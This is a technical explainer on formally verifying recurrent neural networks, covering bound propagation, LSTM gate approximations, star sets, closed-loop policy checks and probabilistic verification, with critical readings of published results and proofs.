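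If we add a second hidden number k with the same weights and input, h and k are always equal, so their difference is always 0. But the intervals only bound each number between 0 and 0.2, which permits h = 0.2 and k = 0. The computed difference therefore ranges from -0.2 to 0.2, so a verifier that uses intervals can't prove even that h and k stay within 0.1 of each other.

The network's reachable pairs all lie on the diagonal of a square, but the intervals describe the whole square. Such a set is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every state the network can reach and possibly others. If no state in the set violates the property, the property holds. If some state does, the verifier has to return "unknown", because the network may never reach that state.

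For some networks the excess grows with every step. In the invented parity network, u never exceeds 1, and at most one of u and v is ever above 0. Interval arithmetic does not track this relation between u and v, so its upper bound on u rises to 1, 2 and 3 after two, three and four letters, and reaches 59 after 60 letters.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can solve the problem of the two identical units by tracking how each hidden number depends on the inputs. After two steps, h and k both equal 0.5x₁ + x₂, so their difference is exactly 0. Most current verifiers therefore compute linear functions of the inputs instead of plain numbers.

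ReLU is linear as long as its argument v keeps the same sign. If v can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, the verifier encloses the graph between two straight lines. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, use

u·v/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u·(v − l)/(u − l)

For l = −1 and u = 1, the lines are 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5. At v = 0 the true value is 0, but the upper line allows 0.5.

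To prove that small changes to an input sequence don't change the winning class, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It computes an interval for the argument of every activation function at every step.
2. It writes the score of a class in terms of the last hidden state and replaces each activation with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
3. It repeats the replacement one step earlier, and so on, until a linear function of x₁, …, x_T bounds the score.
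4. It finds the largest and smallest values of this function over the permitted changes.

If the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the verifier has proved robustness around that sequence.

The sigmoid (σ) and tanh functions are curved everywhere, so the lines that bound them always leave a gap. LSTM gates are even harder to bound because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The output gate, for example, multiplies σ(x) by tanh(y). The graph of this product is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible x and y values, and the verifier has to enclose it between two planes. An LSTM layer has three such products for each hidden unit at each step.

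These gaps accumulate over time. If every step adds an error e and the recurrent weight multiplies the existing error by w, the total after T steps is

e·(1 + w + w² + … + wᵀ⁻¹)

This stays below 2e for w = 0.5, but reaches about 187e after 20 steps for w = 1.2. The real growth can be faster, because a wider range for the hidden state also puts the lines further apart at the next step.

### Tighter planes for LSTM gates

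Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the development of these methods in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*. POPQORN (Ko and colleagues, 2019) was the first to carry linear bounds back through a recurrent network, but it could handle only a limited number of neurons and its bounds were often loose. In 2021, Cert-RNN used tangents to tighten the lines bounding sigmoid and tanh, and treated gate products case by case. Prover, from the same year, chooses each plane by linear programming (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints), minimising the plane's distance from the surface at sampled points. The plane may still cut through the surface between the samples, which would make the method unsound, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary.

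Prover chooses the upper and lower planes separately, while DeepPrism, a tool by Lin and colleagues, chooses them together. The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a prism with slanted ends. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of this distance and a measure of how steeply the planes tilt, using the tilt measure as a stand-in for the prism's surface area. The weight on the distance is 0.674, which the researchers found by trying values in steps of 0.001.

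They tested the tool on MNIST images of handwritten digits, which LSTM networks process as sequences of four or seven frames. For each network, they drew 100 test images and counted those for which the verifier proved that no change of up to ε in any input value alters the answer. They counted any proof that took longer than 120 seconds as a failure. The figures below are for ε = 0.012, or about 3 of 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

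| Frames | Hidden size | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism proved the most cases in every row. The improvement over Prover was largest for small networks and shrank to 7 points at hidden size 128. Every tool's result fell by at least 30 points when the sequence grew from four frames to seven, and seven steps is still very short for a recurrent network.

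A verifier can also divide the rectangle into parts, compute planes for each and combine them with weights that it tunes for the image in question. The combination is safe as long as each plane stays on its own side of the surface over the whole rectangle. With 16 parts, DeepPrism's results for one-layer networks of hidden size 32 were:

| ε | 4 frames | 7 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98% | 98% |
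| 0.011 | 89% | 71% |
| 0.014 | 72% | 32% |
| 0.020 | 23% | 3% |

Lin and colleagues report that once a verifier divides the rectangle, it makes little difference whether it uses their planes or Prover's. The choice of trained network can matter more. At ε = 0.020, a two-layer network of the same hidden size reached 64 per cent with four frames, against 23 per cent for the one-layer network. The table doesn't show whether a low figure is due to loose bounds or a fragile network.

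The proofs for speech cover the preprocessing of the signal, so the perturbation applies to the sound itself. On the Google Speech Commands data, with 35 classes, DeepPrism proved 46 per cent of cases at −100 decibels and 3 per cent at −80, which is one ten-thousandth of the reference amplitude. Division into 16 parts raised these shares to 67 and 6 per cent but took 30 to 45 times as long. Spoken digits were easier, with 72 per cent proved at −80 decibels without division. For film reviews, the share proved fell from 84 per cent at ε = 0.05 to 2 per cent at 0.15. The perturbation for reviews moves the vectors that represent the words, and most of the resulting vectors correspond to no word, so these proofs give little information about what happens when someone rewrites a sentence.

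The article's comparison gives RNN-Guard the same five results (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0 per cent) for spoken digits and film reviews. This is probably a copying error, but it doesn't affect the comparison with Prover.

### Splitting where the error is largest

When linear bounds fail to prove the property, the verifier can divide the problem into cases. Lin and Hong select a neuron whose ReLU argument could have either sign at some time step. They then compute the bounds from that step on twice, once assuming the argument is at most 0 and once assuming it is at least 0. ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the error from that neuron disappears. The proof holds only if the property is proved in both cases.

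In their illustrative example, the winning class's score could initially be as low as 0.18, while a rival's could be as high as 0.21. After one split, the winning class's lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound in both cases (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17), which proves robustness.

Each further split can double the number of cases, so the choice of neurons matters. Lin and Hong rank the candidates with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each hidden number contributes to the score, and keep the top five. They split early time steps first, because a tighter bound there improves all later bounds. No split makes the lines exact for tanh and sigmoid, so in their LSTM experiments they choose the split point that leaves the smallest area between the lines.

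They trained plain recurrent networks on CIFAR10 images, which they cut into sequences, and on digits recorded as pen strokes. For the first 50 samples in each set, they increased the permitted change per step from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the POPQORN bounds failed, and then tried splitting at that value. At hidden size 64 the POPQORN bounds failed at some point for all 50 samples, and splitting then proved the following numbers:

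| Data | Steps | ReLU network | tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 12 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 24 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 10 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 6 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 7 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Smaller networks were usually easier to verify. With hidden size 16 and 45 steps, splitting proved 5 of 50 cases for ReLU and 16 for tanh. For LSTM networks on MNIST, splitting did best at hidden size 8 and two steps, where it proved 38 of 49 failed cases. At seven steps, it proved at most 15 of 50 for every hidden size from 4 to 32.

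These numbers can't be compared with DeepPrism's percentages, which are the shares of samples proved at a fixed ε. A success here means only that splitting extended the proof to the first ε at which the older bounds had failed, often a gain of no more than 0.001. Lin and Hong also kept samples that the network misclassifies, and for those a successful proof shows that a wrong answer is stable.

### Invariants that depend on time

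Splitting still has to work through every step of the sequence. Jacoby and colleagues avoid this by looking for an invariant, as in the example with one hidden number. Their tool, RnnVerify, keeps a single copy of the network. The previous hidden state becomes an ordinary input, and the step number t becomes another. The invariant limits each hidden number between two straight lines in time:

α·(t − 1) ≤ h ≤ β·(t − 1)

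where h is the value just before step t. In their example, the update is h′ = ReLU(h + x), x lies between −3 and 3, and the property is that h stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant h ≤ 3(t − 1) gives at most 12 before step 5 and therefore at most 15 after it.

RnnVerify uses Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks, to check whether one step preserves the invariant and whether the invariant implies the property. If a proposed line is too low, the hidden value can cross it and the invariant fails. If the line is too high, the invariant holds but is too weak to prove the property. A binary search over the slope is enough for a single hidden value. With several, changing one slope can invalidate another, so an optimisation program proposes all the slopes together and Marabou checks them.

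Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks trained to recognise 20 speakers. Each had about 220 neurons, but only one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 hidden numbers. They checked each network on 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, allowing each input value to change by up to 0.01 at each step. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67 per cent) and left the other 931 undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds, and the longest run took about an hour and a half. On a smaller network with a horizon of 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, a tool based on unrolling, had not finished after 24 hours.

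Each query tests only whether the speaker with the second-highest score can overtake the winner, not whether any of the other 18 can, so the queries don't fully establish that the speaker's identity is robust. Unlike speech, each of the 25 original inputs repeats its 40 numbers at every step. The permitted changes can differ from step to step, but only within 0.01 of those values.

RnnVerify proved fewer cases at longer horizons, and the example with h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x) shows why. The tightest straight-line bound that this network preserves is h ≤ 0.1(t − 1), which after 20 steps allows a value of 2, ten times the true limit. With that invariant, the verifier could prove "h is at most 0.2" for only the first three steps, even though the constant bound of 0.2 is also an invariant and proves the property for every length. Jacoby and colleagues observe that the hidden values in their networks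 also usually grow little over time while the straight-line bounds keep rising.

### Star sets

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, offer a method that can also be complete, meaning that it settles every case in its scope if it has enough time. They represent the reachable hidden states as star sets. A star set contains all points of the form

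c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a centre, v₁ to vₘ are fixed vectors, and the numbers α₁ to αₘ satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

For the two identical units, a star gives a tighter bound on their difference than intervals do. After one step, their values form the star with centre (0.05, 0.05) and a single vector (0.05, 0.05), whose coefficient α₁ lies between −1 and 1. The next step halves the centre and the vector and adds the new input, so the centre becomes (0.075, 0.075) and the vectors are (0.025, 0.025) and (0.05, 0.05). The centre and both vectors each have two equal coordinates, so the difference between the units is exactly 0 throughout the set.

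Multiplying a star set by a weight matrix only requires multiplying its centre and vectors, and cutting it at a plane adds one inequality. *NNV* (2020), the paper on the verification tool in which Tran and colleagues implemented their method, notes that both operations are harder for polyhedra in their usual form. Adding the next input to a recurrent network is also simple because the new vectors and inequalities join the existing ones, so the method needs no unrolled copy of the network.

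When a hidden number can have either sign, ReLU forces the exact method to cut the star in two and treat each piece separately. A hidden number whose sign is certain causes no cut. With n hidden numbers, p outputs and T steps, there can be up to 2^(Tn+p) pieces, which is 2¹⁸⁰ for 8 hidden numbers, 20 outputs and 20 steps. The user can avoid this growth by letting the tool over-approximate. A verdict of "proved" is then still reliable, but some cases stay undecided.

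Tran and colleagues report that their exact method was 10 times faster than RNSVerify and their over-approximation was 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier tools. Researchers have since applied star sets to other models. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends NNV to LSTM networks that classify sounds. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a newer tool that adds quantitative verification.

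### A property that states the task

All the experiments so far in this line of work prove robustness, which doesn't show whether the stable answer is right. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) chose a task simple enough that the property being verified could specify the right answer.

Neuroscientists study decisions with the random-dot task, in which a person watches dots that move randomly with a slight overall drift to the left or right, then reports the direction of the drift. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with seven hidden ReLU units to do this task. It runs for 110 steps, with 10 of waiting, 50 of stimulus and 50 of response. During the stimulus, each input is a random number whose mean is positive for one direction and negative for the other. The network's choice is positive if its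 last ten outputs are all at least 0.5, negative if they are all at most −0.5, and undecided otherwise. The training penalised not responding more than guessing, because people and animals in these experiments earn a reward only if they respond.

They checked two properties:

- If all 50 stimulus values are on the same side of zero, the network makes the matching choice.
- If one value points the other way, the network still follows the remaining 49.

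These properties specify correct answers, so a network that always gives the same answer can't satisfy them in both directions. The property about a contrary value also tests a theory of how the network decides. A network that adds up the evidence should hardly react to a single contrary value, while one that responds to sudden peaks might change its answer.

For consistent evidence, Zhang and colleagues checked 30 ranges of stimulus values, in groups of three around five strengths on each side of zero. The property held in 27 ranges and failed in the three around 0.001, the weakest positive strength. It held in the three mirror-image ranges around −0.001. The network probably guesses "negative" when there is almost no evidence, because its training encouraged it to guess. This violates the property, but it is a mild fault for someone who would accept a guess in such cases. Whether it matters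 depends on the minimum strength of evidence that the requirement sets.

No single method settled all 30 ranges within the limit of 100 minutes each. Intervals settled 19, in 0.2 seconds on average. For the others, Zhang and colleagues computed the reachable states as a union of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. When there were too many polytopes, they either merged neighbouring ones, undoing the merge if it was too coarse, or looked for an invariant, which is a region that a step maps into itself. Invariants work well here because the limits on the input stay the same throughout each phase. These methods brought the total settled to 27. The other three had polytopes with too many sides, about 100,000 within 15 steps, but NNV's star sets settled them in half a second each.

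The property about a contrary value was harder to settle. Of 48 cases with the contrary value in one of the first four positions, the invariant method settled 23 and NNV's exact method settled 29. The article says that each method settled four cases that the other did not, which can't be right because their totals differ by six. The article also counts a case as settled whether the property held or failed, so these totals give no evidence about how the network decides.

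The proofs for consistent evidence cover all 50 steps of varying stimulus, but only a small part of the task. In training, the stimulus values had a standard deviation of 0.3. Even at the strongest mean, 1.024, only about 3 trials in 1,000 would have all 50 values inside the widest range the proof covers, and at a mean of 0.128, practically none would. Zhang and colleagues also stated a property closer to the task but did not include it in their experiments. It requires the network to choose correctly whenever the average of the stimulus is far enough from zero, even if individual values point in different directions.

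## Check a recurrent policy in its environment

All the proofs in the previous section take the permitted inputs as given, but a controller's outputs affect what it reads next. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to take, such a controller is called a policy. Verifying a policy requires a model of the environment it acts on, and the verifier has to check the two together as a closed loop.

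Suppose a recurrent network controls a trolley that stands s metres from a buffer, with s between 0 and 1. At each step the network reads s and updates two hidden numbers, which start at 0:

p′ = ReLU(s), q′ = ReLU(q + s)

It then moves the trolley 0.5p′ metres towards the buffer, and it sounds an alarm if q′ is above 2. The property is that the alarm never sounds.

Each move halves the trolley's distance, so from 1 metre away the readings are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Their sum never reaches 2, so the alarm never sounds. But if a verifier lets every reading take any value from 0 to 1, the property fails, because three readings of 1 give q = 3. A hidden state is feasible if some run of the policy in its environment produces it. Here, every feasible hidden state satisfies p + q ≤ 2, so the state with p = 1 and q = 3 is infeasible.

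The proof depends on the trolley as much as on the network. If the wheels slip and the trolley covers only 60 per cent of each commanded move, the readings become 1, 0.7 and 0.49. They add up to 2.19, and the same network sounds the alarm at the third step.

### A pendulum over eight steps

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) knew of no earlier method for verifying agents based on recurrent networks when they wrote *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. Their environment has a state, a function that determines what the policy observes, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and action. A finite set of linear inequalities must describe all of this, at least approximately. The policy is a recurrent network with ReLU units.

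The properties come from a small, bounded part of temporal logic and are of two kinds. One is that a condition C holds after exactly k steps. The other is that C₂ holds within k steps and C₁ holds at every step until C₂ does. Each condition is a linear inequality on the environment's state, or several joined by "or", and one temporal operator can't contain another.

The method unrolls the network and writes the whole loop as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. A solver then looks for a run that violates the property. If it finds one, the tool returns the sequence of states and actions. If no such run exists, the property holds from every starting state in the given set. The method is sound and complete up to the horizon.

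Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool, RNSVerify, on Pendulum-v0, a simulated task in which a policy keeps a pendulum upright with small pushes. Their policy had 16 hidden units and could push left or right with a fixed force. The simulator's equations aren't linear, so the researchers replaced them with a feed-forward ReLU network. The pendulum started at most π/64 radians (2.8 degrees) to the right of vertical, at rest or moving right at up to 0.3 radians per second. They checked whether it would be no more than ε to the left of vertical after n steps, for four values of ε and for n from 1 to 8. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the longest check covered 0.4 seconds.

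For n = 3 and ε = π/70, the tool found a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the policy pushes left three times, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left, past the limit of 0.0449. The run comes from an approximate model and exceeds the limit by only 0.001 radians, but the violation is probably genuine because the simulator's own equations give 0.0464 radians for the same three pushes. Akintunde and colleagues interpret it as the policy letting the pendulum fall. Three steps are too few to show that, because the policy might push the pendulum back at the fourth.

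They tried two ways of unrolling. One transforms all the inputs at the start, and the other adds each input at the step that uses it. At eight steps, the first took between 240 and 693 seconds per check and the second took less than one second. They conclude that the tool scales well with the number of steps, but for ε = π/10 even the faster version went from 0.004 seconds at one step to 32 seconds at seven. (It took only 0.7 seconds at eight, probably because the solver stopped when it found a violation.) *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists poor scaling among the method's limitations, along with the bounded horizon and the need for a linear model.

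### Uncertain environments and unlimited time

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) allows for an environment that isn't fully predictable. Its transition function gives a set of possible next states, and the property must hold whichever one occurs. The environment model must still be linear and the network must still use ReLU, but the network can have several recurrent layers.

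Hosseini and Lomuscio also write a smaller mixed-integer program. The 2019 procedure adds a fresh unrolling at every step, so a check over eight steps contains 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the network's update. Their program defines each step's hidden states from the previous step's, so it needs only eight copies.

Their other algorithm was the first to prove that a condition C holds forever in such a loop. It computes every action the policy could take while the environment stays within C, whatever the history. If C holds at the start and none of these actions can move the environment out of C in one step, C is an invariant.

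This test can fail even when the property is true. For example, the trolley always stays between 0 and 1 metre from the buffer, and the policy's moves range from 0 to 0.5 metres. The algorithm discards the link between position and move that keeps the trolley safe, and combines every position with every move. One combination is a trolley 0.1 metres from the buffer that moves 0.5 metres and hits it, although the policy makes that move only from 1 metre away. Hosseini and Lomuscio published the algorithms as a three-page extended abstract without experiments, so there is no network size or horizon to compare with the pendulum's.

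*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends the approach to several agents and to full linear temporal logic, with linear inequalities in place of propositional letters. It proves that an algorithm can decide every property with a bounded horizon, but that no algorithm can decide all unbounded properties. To speed up the bounded checks, the method first computes bounds on the hidden states, which often determine whether a ReLU is active before the solver starts. On standard reinforcement-learning tasks, the paper reports checks up to ten times faster than earlier methods, and it also verifies unbounded properties.

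One way to refute a property such as "the trolley eventually comes within 0.1 metres of the buffer" is to find a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier combination of environment state and hidden state without having reached the goal. Such a run can repeat the loop forever and never reach the goal. Proving that a condition always holds requires an invariant.

The algorithm as printed can report a lasso where none exists. It computes the set of combinations reachable at each step without reaching the goal, and reports a lasso if two of these sets overlap, but the overlap can come from two different runs. Take the trolley without the running sum q. If it starts at 0.8 metres, it is at 0.2 metres with p = 0.4 after two steps. If it starts at 0.4 metres, it reaches the same combination after one step. The sets overlap, so the algorithm would report that the trolley might never get within 0.1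 metres, although every run does. The article's text correctly defines a lasso as a single run that visits the same combination twice, and a mixed-integer program can require that.

### LSTM controllers

The mixed-integer methods rely on ReLU consisting of two straight pieces, so a user would first have to approximate an LSTM's sigmoid and tanh functions. *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* (Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle, 2023) avoids this approximation by using iSAT, a solver that accepts logical combinations of linear and non-linear constraints, including functions such as the exponential. The paper uses iSAT to verify safety properties of an LSTM's behaviour over time, with control of physical systems as a motivating application.

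With such a solver, the model of the environment wouldn't have to be linear either. Verification would probably be slower, though, because nonlinear constraints are harder to solve than linear ones. In her doctoral thesis, *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, Moradkhani (2024) still describes scalable, automated verification as lacking.

### Forward and backward from an unsafe region

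*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models the environment with a second recurrent network. In the main example, two carts connected by springs and dampers should come to rest. One network with 4 hidden units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates a conventional controller. Joined, they form a single recurrent network whose output is its next input.

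The reachable states form a hybrid zonotope, which is like a star set except that some coefficients can only be −1 or 1. Each ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign adds one such coefficient. With N of these ReLUs, a single hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2ᴺ pieces that the exact star method would have to store separately.

Zhang and Xu compute the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is a starting state and xₜ is the state it leads to at step t. They restrict x₁ to the planned starting region to find the possible values of xₜ (the forward set), and restrict xₜ to an unsafe region to find every start that leads there (the backward set). The system is safe up to the horizon if no forward set overlaps the unsafe region or, equivalently, if no backward set overlaps the starting region. When the sets are exact, the system is safe only if these conditions hold. The user can limit the number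 of ReLUs treated exactly, which makes the sets larger but faster to compute.

For the carts, they analysed the system up to the fifth state, four updates or 0.4 seconds after the start. Only nine ReLUs had an uncertain sign by then, so the exact sets remained manageable. They chose a small unsafe box of positions and velocities and computed the starting states that lead into it. This set is more useful to an engineer than the single run a mixed-integer solver returns, because it shows which starting states to avoid.

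The sets are exact for the two networks but not for the carts, and the article gives no bound on the difference. In its equations, the network that imitates the carts receives only the controller's forces, and its memory starts at zero wherever the carts are. Their starting position can therefore affect the next state only through the controller's reaction, whereas real carts would stay close to where they were. The equations also apply ReLU to the output, so the network could never produce the negative velocities in the unsafe box. The code presumably differs from the text at least on the ReLU.

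### Count the hidden states that lead to a violation

In many reinforcement-learning tasks, nobody has a usable set of equations for the environment. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini present RNN-ProVe, which uses recorded runs instead. It fixes one state of the environment and the observation the policy receives there, then estimates what share of the policy's feasible hidden states at that point would make it choose a forbidden action. The estimate covers only one decision, but it allows for any history that occurs before that decision.

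They show that computing this share exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to a search problem, such as the number of assignments that make a logical formula true. Earlier work showed how to turn such a formula into a neural network whose output is positive exactly for the satisfying assignments, so measuring the set of inputs with a positive output counts those assignments. With the observation fixed, one step of a recurrent policy is a network of this kind that takes the hidden state as its input.

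This result concerns the worst case. Marzari and Marchesini go further and call an exact answer computationally infeasible for any non-trivial policy, but their own baseline computes one for their smallest task in under four minutes. #P-hardness also doesn't rule out a good estimate, which is what RNN-ProVe aims for:

1. While the policy trains, the program records pairs of environment states and hidden states.
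2. It trains a classifier to judge whether a hidden state is feasible in a given environment state.
3. It draws random vectors from the whole range of hidden states and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the policy on each accepted vector, together with the observation o, and reports the share p̂ that lead to a forbidden action.

The total error ε has three parts:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

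Here ê is the classifier's error rate on M held-out pairs, ε_clf allows for the difference between ê and the classifier's true error rate, and ε_ver allows for chance in the final sample of N accepted vectors. The Hoeffding formula for plain sampling gives M from ε_clf and δ_clf, and N from ε_ver and δ_ver, where δ_clf and δ_ver add up to δ. In the paper's example, δ is 0.001, ε is 5 per cent and the classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time. With ε_clf and ε_ver set to 2 per cent each and δ split equally, the formula requires 10,368 held-out pairs and as many accepted vectors (the paper prints 10,362). The number of random draws must be larger, because the classifier rejects some vectors. In the paper's navigation experiments it accepted about one vector in eight, so 10,368 accepted vectors would take more than 80,000 draws.

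### What the experiments found

In the navigation tasks, a policy moves on a grid where obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells. It sees only the neighbouring cells and must not choose a move that hits an obstacle. In the box-pushing tasks, two policies have to push a large box together, and each must choose to push when it is in front of the box. All the policies use a GRU layer. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten for each task and set δ to 0.01. The baseline computes the share from linear bounds. Naive sampling leaves out the classifier and runs the policy on a million random vectors.

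| Task | GRU size | Baseline | Naive sampling | RNN-ProVe, 100,000 draws | RNN-ProVe, 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.62% ± 3.11 | 1.42% ± 1.00 |
| 8×8 grid | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.04% ± 3.33 | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
| 16×16 grid | 12 | timed out | 4.94% | 0.64% ± 4.70 | 0.79% ± 2.61 |
| Box, 10×10 | 16 | – | – | 1.15% ± 2.45 | 1.18% ± 1.76 |
| Box, 20×20 | 32 | – | – | 1.51% ± 2.69 | 1.73% ± 2.12 |

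On the 4×4 grid, naive sampling overestimates the violation rate by a factor of more than 16, because most random hidden-state vectors are infeasible and the policy never learned to handle them. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a verifier has to account for which hidden states can occur. The baseline tested feasibility exactly on this grid. Replacing the exact test with the learned classifier changed the result only from 1.44 to 1.43 per cent, so the classifier worked well there. On the 8×8 grid the baseline relies on the classifier alone, so its agreement with RNN-ProVe can't reveal the classifier's mistakes.

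RNN-ProVe was also much faster. It took less than 0.05 seconds in every row, while the baseline took 223 seconds on the 4×4 grid and 1,051 seconds on the 8×8 grid, and exceeded its 45-minute limit on the 16×16 grid.

The 13 per cent on the 8×8 grid is surprising because these policies had earned good returns in training. The estimate gives every accepted hidden state the same weight, including those that the policy produced while exploring or making mistakes, whereas the average return mostly reflects the common states. So 13 per cent is not the share of runs that end in a collision, but it suggests that the policy would cope badly if something pushed it off its usual path.

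For the 16×16 grid, Marzari and Marchesini report a violation rate below 1 per cent, but their estimate of 0.79 per cent has a margin of 2.61 points, so the true rate could be as high as 3.4 per cent. Most of this margin comes from the classifier, whose error on held-out pairs was 1.64 per cent, so drawing more vectors would hardly reduce it. The margin is also larger than the estimate in both box-pushing tasks.

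The box-pushing figures have two further problems. First, they give the failure rate for the worse of the two policies, although the pair fails if either one does. If the worse policy's rate is 1.73 per cent, the pair's could be as high as 3.46 per cent, before adding the margin. Second, ten times as many draws should yield about ten times as many accepted vectors, as they did on the grids. The number only doubled in both the 10×10 task (from 20,320 to 41,061) and the 20×20 task, and the article doesn't explain why.

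### Whether the classifier's error rate carries over

The margins in the table depend on one step in the proof. Let p* be the true violation rate and p_C the rate among vectors that the classifier accepts. The proof claims that, with probability at least 1 − δ_clf,

|p_C − p*| ≤ ê + ε_clf

and cites Hoeffding's inequality. That inequality relates the error on the held-out pairs to the error on further pairs from the same source. The held-out pairs are a fifth of the data recorded during training, but the vectors used for verification come from the whole range of hidden states. If the two distributions differ, a low error on one doesn't limit the error on the other.

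The article describes only how the program collects feasible examples, so the held-out pairs may all be feasible. If they were, a classifier that accepted everything would have zero held-out error, and RNN-ProVe would become naive sampling. On the 4×4 grid, the theorem would then certify a rate of about 24 per cent with a margin of less than 1 point, although the exact rate is 1.44 per cent. The real classifier is clearly better than this, since it rejects seven vectors in eight, but the proof does not rule out a classifier that accepts everything.

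The word "feasible" is a problem here too. On a grid with finitely many observations and actions, runs of limited length produce only finitely many hidden states, so a random vector from a continuous range will almost never equal one of them. If "feasible" is read literally, the classifier is therefore wrong nearly every time it accepts a random vector. On the 4×4 grid, these errors make up about 13 per cent of all draws, compared with a held-out error of 0.03 per cent. The method makes sense if "feasible" means "close to a hidden state that occurs", but the theorem would then have to specify how close.

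Even with identical distributions, the margins would be too small. The proof defines p* as a share of all hidden states, while RNN-ProVe reports a share of those the classifier accepts. If the classifier errs on a fraction e of all vectors and accepts a fraction a, its mistakes can change the reported share by up to e/a. On the 16×16 grid, e could be 2.1 per cent and a is 12.7 per cent, so classifier errors alone could shift the result by almost 17 points. The corrected margins would be about 4.5 points on the 4×4 grid, 5.3 on the 8×8 grid and 17 on the 16×16 grid. The 8×8 policies would still have a rate of at least 8 per cent, so that finding would hold, but the 16×16 result would be too imprecise to be of much use.

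Measuring the classifier's error on the vectors used for verification would fix this step. But that requires knowing which of those vectors are feasible, and Marzari and Marchesini had an exact test of feasibility only for the 4×4 grid.

Another option, which needs no classifier, is to run the finished policy many times from random starts, with some random actions mixed in, and check one decision from each run. Every hidden state checked is then feasible because a run produced it, and the bounds for plain sampling apply. With 127,015 runs, the same as the number of accepted vectors on the 16×16 grid, the margin at 99 per cent confidence would be 0.46 percentage points, so an observed rate of 0.79 per cent would mean a true rate of at most 1.25 per cent for runs of this kind. The sample would contain few hidden states that the policy rarely produces, so a classifier that worked reliably on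 those would still be useful.

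## Check that the result covers the deployed network

The result for a policy depends on how accurate the model of its environment is, and the network analysed is often an idealized version of the deployed one. Most proofs apply to a formula with exact real numbers, while the program people use rounds every intermediate result, runs on particular hardware and receives inputs that other code has already processed.

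### Questions that no algorithm can decide

With exact arithmetic, recurrent networks are extremely powerful. In 1995 Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a network with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one machine step per time step. Their network has to go on computing after it has read its input, which the networks in common use don't do. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, therefore studied a more ordinary kind. It has a single ReLU layer with rational weights, predicts the probability of each next letter, and stops when the text ends. They proved that no algorithm can answer these questions for every such network:

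- Do the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1? (If not, the network may go on writing forever.)
- Do two networks give every text the same probability?
- What is the smallest network that gives the same probabilities?
- Which text is the most probable?

For the first question, part of the hidden state simulates a Turing machine. While the machine runs, the chance of ending the text shrinks at every step, so the total chance over an endless run is less than 15 per cent. If the machine halts, the chance of ending rises towards 1 and the text is certain to end. An algorithm that could always decide whether the text is certain to end could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

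Bollig uses a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a network accepts at least one word. Each domino in a set has one string of binary digits on top and another at the bottom, and there are unlimited copies of each domino. The task is to lay a row in which the top and the bottom spell the same string. If domino A has 110 over 1 and domino B has 1 over 101, the row AB is a solution because the top and the bottom both spell 1101. No algorithm can tell for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists, even if every string starts with 1.

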